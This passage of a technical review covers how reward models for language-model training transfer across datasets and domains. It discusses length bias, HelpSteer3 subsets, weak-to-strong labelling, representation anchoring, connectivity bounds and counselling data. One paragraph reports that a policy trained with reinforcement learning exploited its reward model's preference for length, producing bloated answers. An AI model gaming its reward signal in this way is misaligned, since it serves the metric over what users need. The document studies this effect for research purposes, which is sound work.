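The amount of data matters surprisingly little. Fewer than 5,000 STEM pairs give almost exactly the same overall scores as all 40,000 pairs. Adding the multilingual part to the other three causes negative transfer on English questions, lowering the score from 79.9% to 78.5% on RM-Bench and from 73.7% to 68.9% on JudgeBench.

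The reward models transfer zero-shot to safety. Every model scores at least 88% on RM-Bench's safety questions, even though Wang and colleagues had removed unsafe prompts and answers from the dataset. Much of this success probably comes from the underlying language model, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The two answers in a safety pair are also easier to tell apart than those in other pairs, because one typically refuses and the other complies.

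The multilingual model's 82.4% was well above the 70.1% that Liu and colleagues had reported as the best result. In September 2025, NVIDIA listed a later scalar reward model at 83.6%, only 1.2 points higher. The size of the multilingual model's lead over the English model depends on how the scores are averaged. The overall score gives each of the four subjects equal weight, so the 129 chat questions count as much as the 529 in mathematics. The multilingual model is 10.8 points ahead on chat and 3.7 on safety, but about two points behind on both mathematics and code. If every question counts equally, its overall lead shrinks from 2.5 points to about 1.

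Small differences elsewhere in the table deserve little weight. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates and several stopping points for each combination and reported the best settings they found, which differ from row to row. The smaller subsets also have a lot of sampling error. In JudgeBench's coding section, for example, one pair changes the score by 2.4 points.

### Why code comparisons did not help with code

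The code-only model scores 65.5% on RM-Bench's code questions. The multilingual-only and STEM-only models, trained on practically no code comparisons, score slightly higher, at 66.8% and 68.5%. On JudgeBench's coding problems, the code-only model scores 54.8%, the lowest of all nine models. Leaving the code part out of the full mixture raises the RM-Bench code score from 66.1% to 68.4% and doesn't change the JudgeBench coding score of 71.4%.

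Wang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in criteria. The programs in both benchmarks come from short exercises and programming contests, where all that matters is whether the code works. Their labellers were also told to look for code comments and good coding style. The code labellers mentioned length or detail in 38% of their written reasons, compared with 31% in the general part.

The rest of the code-only row fits this explanation. The model scores highest of all the models on RM-Bench's easy level (94.0%) and lowest on the hard level (52.2%), so it relies heavily on how elaborate an answer looks. Professional programmers may be right to prefer well-commented code, and this model might suit a developer who wants a reward model for everyday programming, but neither benchmark can show that.

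This shift changed the criteria but hardly changed the topic, and it did more harm than a shift to a new topic with similar criteria. STEM labellers mentioned correctness more often than any other group, in 62% of their comments, and a reward model trained on the STEM part does better on code than one trained on the code part.

The code pairs may still be useful. The English model, which was trained with them, has the best RM-Bench code score in the table, at 69.3%. The table has no model trained on the general and STEM parts alone, so it is unclear whether the English model would do better or worse without the code pairs. The code-only model is also the best of the nine on JudgeBench's knowledge questions (74.0%), a surprising result that Wang and colleagues don't explain.

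### Length and the multilingual model

The English and multilingual models are almost equally good at detecting errors when style is held constant. When both answers are concise, the English model scores the correct one higher 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. The models differ in how much an answer's length skews their scores.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | English model | Multilingual model |
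|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Concise | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Concise | Detailed | 59.8 | 78.3 |
| Concise | Detailed, with Markdown | 54.9 | 76.7 |
| Detailed | Detailed | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Detailed | Detailed, with Markdown | 75.8 | 79.8 |

When the wrong answer is detailed and the right one concise, the English model's accuracy falls by 24.8 points and the multilingual model's by only 6.4. When both answers are detailed, adding Markdown to the wrong one lowers accuracy by less, 7.5 points for the English model and 4.0 for the multilingual one. On the easy level, where length favours the right answer, the English model's preference for detailed answers helps it, and it scores 92.1% against the multilingual model's 86.5%.

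Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels. In every part of the dataset, the chosen answers are longer on average than the rejected ones, despite the instruction to prefer the shorter answer in a tie. The gap is 19.4% in code, 10.6% in STEM, 8.7% in general and 3.6% in multilingual. A reward model trained on the multilingual pairs is therefore less likely to score answers higher for being longer.

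The models trained on single parts mostly support this. Code has the largest length gap and the lowest hard-level accuracy, while multilingual has the smallest gap and the highest accuracy. General and STEM lie in between, but the one with the larger gap has the higher accuracy.

A length gap of 10 or 20% could cause a 25-point drop because RM-Bench tests much larger differences. In its chat section, the concise right answers average 40 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words) and the detailed wrong ones average 406, so the reward model has to extrapolate a mild preference to a tenfold difference. This may be why the multilingual model's lead is largest in chat.

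The results for the mixtures are harder to reconcile with the explanation. If the length gap in the labels were decisive, removing the code part from the full dataset should improve hard-level accuracy, because code has by far the largest gap. Instead, accuracy falls from 71.9% to 69.3%. The explanation also doesn't fit the Markdown results. Chosen answers contain more bold text and headings than rejected ones, and the relative difference is at least as large in the multilingual part as in the others, yet the multilingual model has the weaker preference for Markdown.

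Several other differences between the parts could have contributed:

- **Labelling company.** Translated's labellers often judged two answers to be about equal, while Scale AI's more often called one clearly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies train their labellers differently. The version of the Bradley-Terry loss they used gives strong preferences more weight, so hedged labels would also change the reward model less. Since Translated labelled only the multilingual part, its effect can't be separated from the effect of language.
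- **Source of prompts.** The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT and may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the answers. But the code prompts came from ShareGPT too, and the code-only model is the most easily distracted by length.
- **Amount of data.** The multilingual part is a quarter the size of the other three combined, so its model had less opportunity to pick up habits. Again the code part counts against this, since it is about the same size. WorldPM also became less dependent on length as it saw more data, not more so.
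- **Language.** A preference for long answers learned from Chinese or Korean text might not carry over fully to English. None of the reported experiments tests this.

The length gap is the best supported of these explanations because it is the only one that predicts the poor result for code. Training on English pairs selected to have a length gap of 3.6% would test it directly. If the resulting model resisted length bias as well as the multilingual one, the length gap would be enough to explain the result, without the company or the language.

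### A better benchmark score and a weaker policy

A developer choosing by RM-Bench would pick the multilingual model. Wang and colleagues tested it, the English model and an older NVIDIA reward model in separate reinforcement learning runs. Each run trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which wrote four answers to each prompt.

They evaluated the policies on three sets of chat prompts, with language models as judges. The policies ranked the same on all three sets. The last column of the table gives the average answer length, in characters, on one of the sets, Arena Hard.

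| Reward model used | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard | MT Bench | WildBench | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 62.4 | 8.29 | 52.5 | 3,020 |
| English | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 | 9.24 | 60.0 | 10,203 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 8.81 | 55.5 | 2,946 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 | 9.04 | 58.9 | 3,558 |

The multilingual reward model has the highest RM-Bench score, but the policy trained with it was the weakest of the three. That policy scored 69.8 on Arena Hard, compared with 87.0 for the policy trained with the English model. It also scored 11 points below the policy trained with the older reward model, even though the older model scores nearly 12 points lower than the multilingual one on RM-Bench and below chance on the benchmark's hard level. JudgeBench scores match these results better, because the English model ranks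 first, but the multilingual model still ranks above the older one.

Style probably explains part of this reversal. The policy trained with the English model writes answers more than three times as long as before and uses an average of 9 headings per answer, up from 0.6. One prompt asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as plain text. The policy trained with the multilingual model wrote a tune and a short explanation. The one trained with the English model added an introduction to the notation, a commentary on the tune, a list of software and five tips for composing. Wang and colleagues think beginners might appreciate this, and that users can skip what they don't need. They also acknowledge that the policy exploited the reward model's preference for length, going far beyond anything in the preference data.

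But length can't be the whole explanation. The older model's policy wrote answers only about a fifth longer than those of the multilingual model's policy, and still won easily. It also used more than twice as much bold text, which may have helped with the judges.

The comparison is also not entirely fair because the training runs differed. Each policy trained on the prompts from its own reward model's training data, so the multilingual model's policy trained on prompts in other languages and was then tested almost entirely in English. The English model's policy also trained for 430 steps, compared with 90 for the multilingual model's, and at a lower learning rate, because an earlier attempt at the higher rate had collapsed. The difference in prompts might explain the older model's advantage, but the number of steps does not, since the older model's policy trained for only 100 steps at the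 same learning rate as the multilingual one. Measuring how much of the gap is due to the reward models would require training both policies on the same English prompts and correcting the judges' scores for length and formatting.

Liu and colleagues had only thin evidence for presenting RM-Bench as a good predictor of policy quality. They used only four reward models and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between benchmark scores and policy performance in mathematics, code and safety, which is higher than the 0.21 they give for RewardBench.

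RM-Bench also found that reward models with higher hard-level accuracy in chat produced policies whose scores depended less on style. The NVIDIA results are consistent with this, since the reward model with the best hard-level score barely changed the length of its policy's answers. RM-Bench may therefore predict fairly well whether a policy will become long-winded, but it may not predict how AI judges will rate the policy's answers, especially if those judges like long-winded ones.

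### Generative reward models and the full mixture

The scalar models did worse when trained on all four parts than when trained on only the English parts or only the multilingual part. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the parts treat style. That could explain the results on RM-Bench, but it explains those on JudgeBench less easily, because the two answers in a JudgeBench pair have a similar style and the English model still loses almost five points when the multilingual data is added.

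Generative reward models coped better with the mixture. Wang and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the labellers' ratings.

| Training data | Scalar, RM-Bench | Generative, RM-Bench | Scalar, JudgeBench | Generative, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual part | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| All four parts | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |

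The full mixture now scores highest on JudgeBench. On RM-Bench, it roughly ties with the English parts but still trails the multilingual part by 1.5 points. Averaging the scores from 32 separate critiques improves all the generative models, to as much as 85.5% on RM-Bench (multilingual) and 78.6% on JudgeBench (all four parts), but the best training data for each benchmark stays the same.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model that writes a critique first can adapt better to the different parts. A written analysis might, for example, apply coding style to a programming question and ignore it elsewhere, whereas a scalar model has to produce a single number without intermediate steps. But the critique-writing models also started from a different language model, which had 49 billion parameters and extra training in reasoning. When the team trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write critiques,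 using all four parts, it reached only 72.5% on RM-Bench and 53.4% on JudgeBench, much worse than the scalar reward model built from the same language model and data. Writing a critique seems to help only if the model can already reason well.

The generative model also needs far more computing than the scalar model. Training it on the full dataset took 3,264 node-hours (a node here is a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 processors), compared with 30. Each judgement takes more than 100 times as much, before any averaging over 32 critiques. Wang and colleagues consider this impractical for reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to score a great many answers, and they used only scalar models to train their policies.

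## Training on one chat dataset and testing on another

The four parts of HelpSteer3-Preference came from a single project, but developers who reuse public data often face a bigger change. They use another team's dataset because it is also described as measuring "helpfulness" or "harmlessness", even though its prompts, answers and labellers are different.

### An early success and an early reversal

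In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with the labellers on 69.7% of the Reddit pairs and 66.5% of the news pairs. Labellers agreed with each other slightly more often, on 70.8% and 66.9%. Relative to labeller agreement, the model did about as well on news as on Reddit, so its lower score on news mostly reflects how much people disagree about news summaries.

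However, a rule that always picks the longer summary would have matched the labellers on 62.4% of the news pairs and 56.9% of the Reddit pairs. The reward model beat this rule by about 13 points on Reddit but only 4 points on news. It also chose the longer news summary 64.7% of the time. Some of the apparent transfer may be a preference for longer summaries that happened to suit the news pairs.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found negative transfer between the two datasets they collected, which became the halves of HH-RLHF. For the helpful half, crowdworkers asked a language model for assistance and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more *harmful* answer, which counts as the rejected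 one in training.

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. Models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data scored far below 50% on the other type, so they had learned preferences that the other type's labels reverse. Labellers preferred answers that engaged with the request in the helpfulness data, but in the harmlessness data a plain refusal was often enough to be preferred.

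The way Bai and colleagues collected the data made this worse. Crowdworkers always continued the conversation from the more harmful answer, so the dataset had many examples of what to avoid but few of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Some early policies responded to any displeasure from users with advice to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues recommended asking labellers to choose the best answer instead.

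The conflict largely disappeared when the training data included both halves, especially for large models. Multiplying the weight of the harmlessness loss by ten reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest, with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models first identify the kind of request, then apply the matching standard. A model can't learn this from one half alone. Adding the Reddit summaries to the mixture did not harm large models, so direct conflicts like this may be unusual.

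Whether helpfulness or harmlessness data gives better results on helpfulness tests depends on the test. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpful data, harmless data and both. The helpful-only models do best on standard helpfulness tests, but the harmless-only models beat them on adversarial ones, where the rejected answer looks helpful but is misleading or imprecise. Harmlessness training may make a model less likely to reward answers that only sound cooperative. Or it may just weaken the preference for long answers, since the chosen answer in harmlessness data is usually the shorter one.

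### Three helpful and three harmless datasets

Le and colleagues tested transfer between datasets with the same stated goal. For helpfulness, they used the helpful half of HH-RLHF ("Anthropic Helpful"), HelpSteer3-Preference and UltraFeedback. For harmlessness, they used the harmless half of HH-RLHF ("Anthropic Harmless"); PKU-SafeRLHF, which marks the safer of two answers; and RAIL, which applies several criteria for responsible AI. They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on all three that shared its goal.

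The tables show the accuracy, in per cent, of models trained on each dataset's own labels. The first figure is for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the second is for Qwen3-8B. Both are averages over three training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 / 71.3 | 67.8 / 65.4 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
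| UltraFeedback | 64.7 / 63.0 | 71.3 / 69.7 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

Every model does better than chance on every test set, so some of what it learns transfers, but the losses can be large. On the helpful datasets, a model trained on another dataset scores 8.4 points lower on average than one trained on the target dataset. Llama's worst case is training on HelpSteer3 and testing on Anthropic Helpful, where its accuracy is 61.0%, compared with 72.6% when it is trained on Anthropic Helpful. It loses about half of its advantage over chance, even though both datasets record people's judgements of helpfulness.

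These two datasets have little else in common. The chosen answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, so a model trained to compare long, polished answers has to choose between two short replies. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effects of prompts, answer styles and labelling rules.

The average loss on the harmless datasets is only 2.0 points, but it rises to 5.9 without PKU-SafeRLHF as a test set. Models trained on RAIL or Anthropic Harmless score 3 to 7 points higher on that test set than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, even though RAIL has less than a third as many pairs. Le and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps many of PKU-SafeRLHF's training pairs compare two unsafe answers that differ only slightly, and the other datasets teach the basic distinction between safe and unsafe answers more clearly.

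A difference in difficulty between two datasets can make transfer look lopsided. Llama scores 67.8% when trained on Anthropic Helpful and tested on HelpSteer3, but only 61.0% in the other direction. The second score is lower because Anthropic Helpful is harder, even for a model trained on it. Relative to a model trained on the target dataset, the loss is almost the same in both directions, at 11.6 and 11.7 points.

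*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) shows the same problem in ordinary Bradley-Terry models trained on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and an 80,000-pair collection from Skywork.

| Trained on | Tested on HH-RLHF | Skywork | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72.2 | 74.0 | 71.1 |
| Skywork | 61.9 | 92.6 | 71.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 58.1 | 82.6 | 81.1 |

The model trained on HH-RLHF scores 71.1% on UltraFeedback, while the model trained on UltraFeedback scores only 58.1% on HH-RLHF, a gap of 13.0 points. These scores are 10.0 and 14.1 points below those of models trained on the target dataset, so by this measure the gap is only 4.1 points. The harmless half of HH-RLHF may explain part of this remaining gap. In Le and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model trained on UltraFeedback scored 64.7% on the helpful half. If the same held here and the two halves were equally large,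 a total of 58.1% would mean about 51.5% on the harmless half, which is close to guessing.

Accuracy on held-out pairs from a model's own training dataset is also a poor predictor of its accuracy on other datasets. The Skywork model has by far the highest accuracy on its own dataset, 92.6%, while the HH-RLHF model reaches only 72.2% on its own. On UltraFeedback, however, the Skywork model is less than a point ahead of the HH-RLHF model.

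### Labels from a weaker model

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. Researchers use it to simulate a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. It also resembles the common practice of using a language model as a cheap labeller.

The procedure splits the source dataset in half and trains a weak teacher on the true labels of the first half. The teacher has 1 billion parameters for Llama or 1.7 billion for Qwen. It then scores the answers in each pair of the second half, and the Bradley-Terry model converts those scores into a probability q that answer A is better than answer B. The strong student, with 8 billion parameters, is trained to reproduce q without the true labels of those pairs. When q is close to 0.5, the student is therefore trained to favor neither answer strongly.

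Three measures compare the student with its teacher. Let S be the source dataset, T the target, and Acc(m, T) the pairwise accuracy of model m on T.

- Raw gain: Acc(student, S) − Acc(teacher, S)
- Absolute out-of-domain gain: Acc(student, T) − Acc(teacher, T)
- Net transfer score: the absolute out-of-domain gain minus max(0, Acc(teacher, S) − Acc(student, S))

The last term of the net transfer score penalizes a student that does worse than its teacher on the source. If the student does at least as well, the penalty is zero and the second and third measures are equal.

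Transfer from UltraFeedback to HelpSteer3 succeeds by all three measures. With plain weak-to-strong training, the Llama student beats its teacher by 1.7 points on UltraFeedback and by 5.8 on HelpSteer3, so the net transfer score is also 5.8. In the other direction, from HelpSteer3 to UltraFeedback, the Qwen student gains only 0.2 points on UltraFeedback and loses 3.1 on HelpSteer3, for a net transfer score of −2.9.

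A student model can also improve on its source dataset and get worse on another. Le and colleagues tried a variant that favors the student's own confident predictions over the teacher's labels. When they used it to train Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on that dataset but fell by 0.4 on Anthropic Harmless. A drop that small could be chance, but the source gain clearly did not carry over.

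The net transfer score uses a weak teacher as its baseline, so a negative score does not establish negative transfer, and a high score can go with poor accuracy. One Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 has a net transfer score of 8.2 on Anthropic Helpful, one of the highest in the study, but is right on only 61.2% of the pairs. The score is high because the teacher was right on only 53.0%.

The penalty can also give the best model for the target domain a low score. Another method, SEAM, has the strong model write reasons for and against each answer before the weak model chooses a label. Its Llama student reached 62.9% on Anthropic Helpful, the best result for that transfer, but lost 15.7 points on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score is −5.7. That loss matters to a developer who needs one model for both domains, but not to one who will use the model only in the target domain.

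Weak labels lower scores less than the change of dataset does. Across all 24 transfers, models trained on true source labels score 5.2 points lower on average than models trained on the target dataset. Replacing the true labels with the weak teacher's lowers the average by another 1.2 points.

### Keeping the student close to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one dataset overwrites general features of the pretrained language model with features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, penalises the student when its internal representations move too far from those of the original model.

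During training, a frozen copy of the pretrained model reads the same prompts and answers as the student. At every token t of an answer y, the final layer of the student produces a list of d numbers, h(t), and the final layer of the copy produces h₀(t). The penalty for an answer of T tokens is the average squared difference between the two:

D(x, y) = (1 / (d·T)) Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The loss for a pair of answers A and B is then

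L = L_pref + λ [D(x, A) + D(x, B)]

L_pref is the usual loss for matching the teacher's labels, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. If λ is zero, this is plain weak-to-strong training. If λ is very large, the student can hardly adapt. The frozen copy makes training about 14% slower but isn't needed afterwards.

Anchoring was best or tied for best among four methods in 41 of 60 comparisons, but that count overstates its advantage on transfer. The comparisons consist of 12 raw gains, 24 out-of-domain gains and 24 net transfer scores. Anchored students never fell below their teachers on the source, so their out-of-domain gains and net transfer scores are identical. Methods whose students did fall below their teachers there could only do worse against anchoring on the net score. By accuracy on the target, anchoring came first in 11 of the 24 transfers, though no other method came first in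 more than seven.

Anchoring helps modestly on average. Students trained without the anchor score 6.4 points lower than models trained on the target, and anchored students score 5.5 points lower. Models trained on true source labels still score 5.2 points lower, so anchoring recovers most of the accuracy lost to weak labels but little of the accuracy lost to the mismatch between datasets. For example, in the move from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, anchoring raises the Llama student from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as the 61.0% achieved with true labels.

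The same method fails with Qwen. The small teacher and the plain student both score 59.4% on Anthropic Helpful, while the anchored student scores 56.8%. Changing the anchor's strength or attaching it to the middle layers does not help. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on true labels scores 58.4%, below the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, so the weak labels can't be the main cause. The larger model may have learned more patterns specific to HelpSteer3.

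Le and colleagues tested whether simpler limits on fine-tuning would work as well as anchoring. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, stopping early and training fewer parameters both improved transfer, but less than anchoring did. Penalising changes in the model's weights, instead of its representations, gained more over the teacher on UltraFeedback (9.0 points against 7.9) but less on Anthropic Helpful (4.2 against 8.2). Limiting how far fine-tuning changes the model therefore seems useful, but the best way to do so depends on the target dataset.

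The anchor also has to be weak. Le and colleagues tried three values of λ, and the smallest, 0.0001, worked best. An even smaller one might work better. Students trained with 0.0001 moved further from the pretrained model than those trained with stronger anchors, so staying close to that model is not a goal in itself.

A small experiment suggests that the gains carry over to choosing answers. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four UltraFeedback answers 45.2% of the time without the anchor and 48.9% with it, compared with 25% for random guessing. An anchored student trained on UltraFeedback reached 55.5%. All the anchored models learned from weak labels, so it is unclear whether anchoring would help a developer who has true labels for the source.

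### Margin and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives one theoretical account of why a dataset might transfer well to one target and badly to another. Assuming that there is a true scoring function, how well a model can recover its ordering from a given set of comparisons depends on two quantities, margin and connectivity.

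The margin is the difference between the true scores of two answers. If answer A is 2 points better than answer B, a reward model can misjudge the difference by almost 2 points and still rank them correctly. With a margin of 0.1, a tiny error can reverse the order. A test dataset is therefore easier when its margins are large.

Connectivity measures whether the training comparisons provide information about the differences that matter in the target. Suppose a reward model scores answers by only two features, correctness and politeness. If the answers in every training pair differ only in politeness, the model can learn how much weight to give politeness but nothing about correctness. A scoring function that ignores correctness and one that weights it heavily fit these pairs equally well, but they score target pairs differently when one answer is wrong.

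Pukdee and colleagues turn this into a worst-case ratio. For a scoring function f, write Δf for the difference between its scores for the two answers in a pair. Then

connectivity = the smallest value, over all f and g, of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_target[(Δf − Δg)²]

E_train and E_target are averages over the training and target pairs, and f and g range over all scoring functions the model could learn. A low value means two functions can agree closely on the training pairs while disagreeing widely on the target pairs. If the training and target pairs have the same distribution, the ratio is always 1.

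In the example above, connectivity is 0. Now suppose the training answers differ slightly in correctness, with an average squared difference of 0.04 per pair, compared with 1 in the target pairs. If politeness varies equally in both sets and is unrelated to correctness, connectivity is 0.04.

The two quantities combine into a lower bound on accuracy, which holds with high probability for any chosen margin k:

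accuracy ≥ (share of target pairs with a true margin of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity)

C is larger for more flexible models and shrinks with more training pairs. If 90% of the target pairs have a margin of at least 1 and C is 0.02, the bound guarantees 80% accuracy when connectivity is 0.2. When connectivity is 0.04, it guarantees only 40%, which is worse than guessing and therefore uninformative. More training data can make up for low connectivity by reducing C, but not if connectivity is zero.

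In experiments with artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues varied how good the rejected answers were. Connectivity was low when nearly all of these answers were very bad or nearly all were very good, because such pairs cover a narrow range of possible comparisons. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, as expected of a worst-case measure.

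They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. They trained only the linear head, leaving the underlying language model unchanged. An existing Skywork reward model relabelled the test pairs. SHP is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset of Reddit votes.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
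|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have clear margins but low connectivity to UltraFeedback. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low connectivity to the two datasets' emphasis on safety. SHP has the smallest margins, but it covers the target comparisons best and transfers better than either of those datasets. UltraFeedback has the largest margins and fairly high connectivity, and it gives the highest accuracy.

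The pattern fits the theory, but it rests on only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF does about as well as HH-RLHF despite having a quarter of the connectivity. The connectivity estimates also look unreliable. UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set should be close to 1, but the table lists it as 0.0009, lower than SHP's. The measure depends on the single worst direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, which is very hard to estimate from a few thousand pairs. The estimates may still be good enough to rank datasets, but they can't be used in the bound to predict accuracy.

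Connectivity is practical because a developer can compute it from unlabelled target pairs, before paying experts to label them. But because it doesn't use target labels, it can't detect a shift in criteria. The theory assumes that one true scoring function applies to both source and target. If two datasets contained the same pairs with opposite labels, their connectivity would be 1, the maximum, but a model that learned the first dataset perfectly would get every pair in the second wrong.

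## Adding specialist comparisons to a general dataset

A developer who has some preference pairs from the target domain can combine them with general pairs, but each kind of data may make the reward model less accurate on the other. An early study tested this approach on artificial domains, and later studies tested it on counselling, long documents and law.

### Four personas and three training stages

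In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) wanted a reward model to learn one group's preferences without losing those that most people share. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions as a researcher (academy), a corporate manager (business), a talk-show host (entertainment) and a poet (literature and art). In the business domain, the manager's answer is chosen over the other personas' answers and a plain answer.

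The same two answers therefore have opposite labels in different domains, so little besides the criterion changes from one domain to another. But the criterion is mainly tone of voice. A reward model can do well in the literature domain by recognising how ChatGPT imitates a poet, and no expert checked whether researchers or managers would prefer the answers labelled as better for their domains.

Cheng and colleagues started from a language model with 7 billion parameters, either LLaMA or Alpaca (LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 example answers). They trained it first on general preferences, then on pairs from one domain. The general data was either HH-RLHF alone (91,000 pairs) or HH-RLHF plus two other collections. The table gives accuracy on held-out persona pairs, averaged over the four domains.

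| Starting model | General stage | Final stage | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | None | Persona pairs | 77.9 |
| Alpaca | None | Persona pairs | 77.9 |
| LLaMA | HH-RLHF | Persona pairs | 83.1 |
| Alpaca | HH-RLHF | Persona pairs | 80.4 |
| LLaMA | All three collections | Persona pairs | 82.2 |
| LLaMA | HH-RLHF | Persona pairs, with imitation loss | 82.9 |

The general stage adds about five points for LLaMA, though comparisons about helpfulness and harm seem unlikely to teach a model much about a talk-show host's style. Part of the gain may simply come from more training, since Cheng and colleagues went through the persona pairs only once, at a low learning rate, and did not try a longer final stage.

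The paper measures general ability as accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs and plots it as curves, without exact figures. This accuracy fell as the model learned a persona, and it fell faster for Alpaca than for LLaMA. Using all three collections in the general stage preserved more general accuracy but lowered accuracy on the persona pairs by about one point.

The most effective step was to add the language-modelling loss that Askell and colleagues had used, here called an imitation loss, in the final stage:

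L = L_rank + μ L_imitation

L_rank is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and L_imitation is computed on the prompt and the chosen answer. With μ = 0.1, the model kept much more of its general accuracy and lost only 0.2 points on the persona pairs. With μ = 1, it also kept general accuracy, but the drop on the persona pairs was no longer negligible. Adding the imitation loss in the general stage instead also slowed the later decline, but general accuracy started lower.

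Cheng and colleagues did not mix general pairs into the final stage, which would have been the most direct way to prevent forgetting. Later experiments combined general and specialist comparisons.

### Counselling comparisons at a fixed budget

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built PsyCoPref, a dataset of about 36,000 comparisons between replies to people seeking counselling. They gathered 26,483 descriptions of personal problems and had four language models, drawn from a pool of 20, answer each one as a therapist. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles written with experts in social work and psychiatry. Some principles are general, such as clarity and avoiding harm, while others are specific to counselling, such as encouraging clients to explore their feelings and recognising how ready they are to change.

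The dataset includes only pairs whose average scores differed by at least one point. Two psychotherapists judged 200 of these pairs. They agreed with each other on 87% and, on average, with GPT-4o's labels on 88.5%.

Existing reward models varied widely in accuracy on the counselling test. Skywork's reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B was right on 57.9% of the pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right on 80.1% when asked which reply was better. A reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer2 was right on 81.7%. The choice of general data can therefore change accuracy on a specialist test by more than 20 points, even with similar underlying models.

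In the mixing experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on counselling data, HelpSteer2 or an equal mix of the two, using 10,000 pairs in each case. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model gives to its preferences and how often those preferences are correct.

| Training pairs | Counselling accuracy (%) | RewardBench accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Calibration error on RewardBench (points) |
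|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 counselling | 96.3 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 12.7 |
| 5,000 counselling + 5,000 HelpSteer2 | 95.8 | 89.6 | 92.7 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 HelpSteer2 | 85.5 | 88.8 | 87.1 | 3.8 |

The mixture is nearly as good as pure counselling data on the counselling test and slightly better than pure HelpSteer2 on the general one. Training on counselling data alone lowers the RewardBench score by about 14 points and makes the model's probabilities much less reliable. Code comparisons also seem to be a weak basis for general judgement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a reward model trained on a code-only dataset averages 61.6% over seven general benchmarks, compared with 68.8% for one trained on UltraFeedback.

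The 10-point gain on the counselling test is too large to be due to chance, but it partly reflects how Zhang and colleagues made the test. The same pool of models wrote the training and test replies, and GPT-4o labelled both. The counselling-trained models agree with GPT-4o's labels more often than the two therapists do, so their highest scores show how well they predict GPT-4o's labels rather than how well they judge counselling.

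### Did counselling data improve general judgement?

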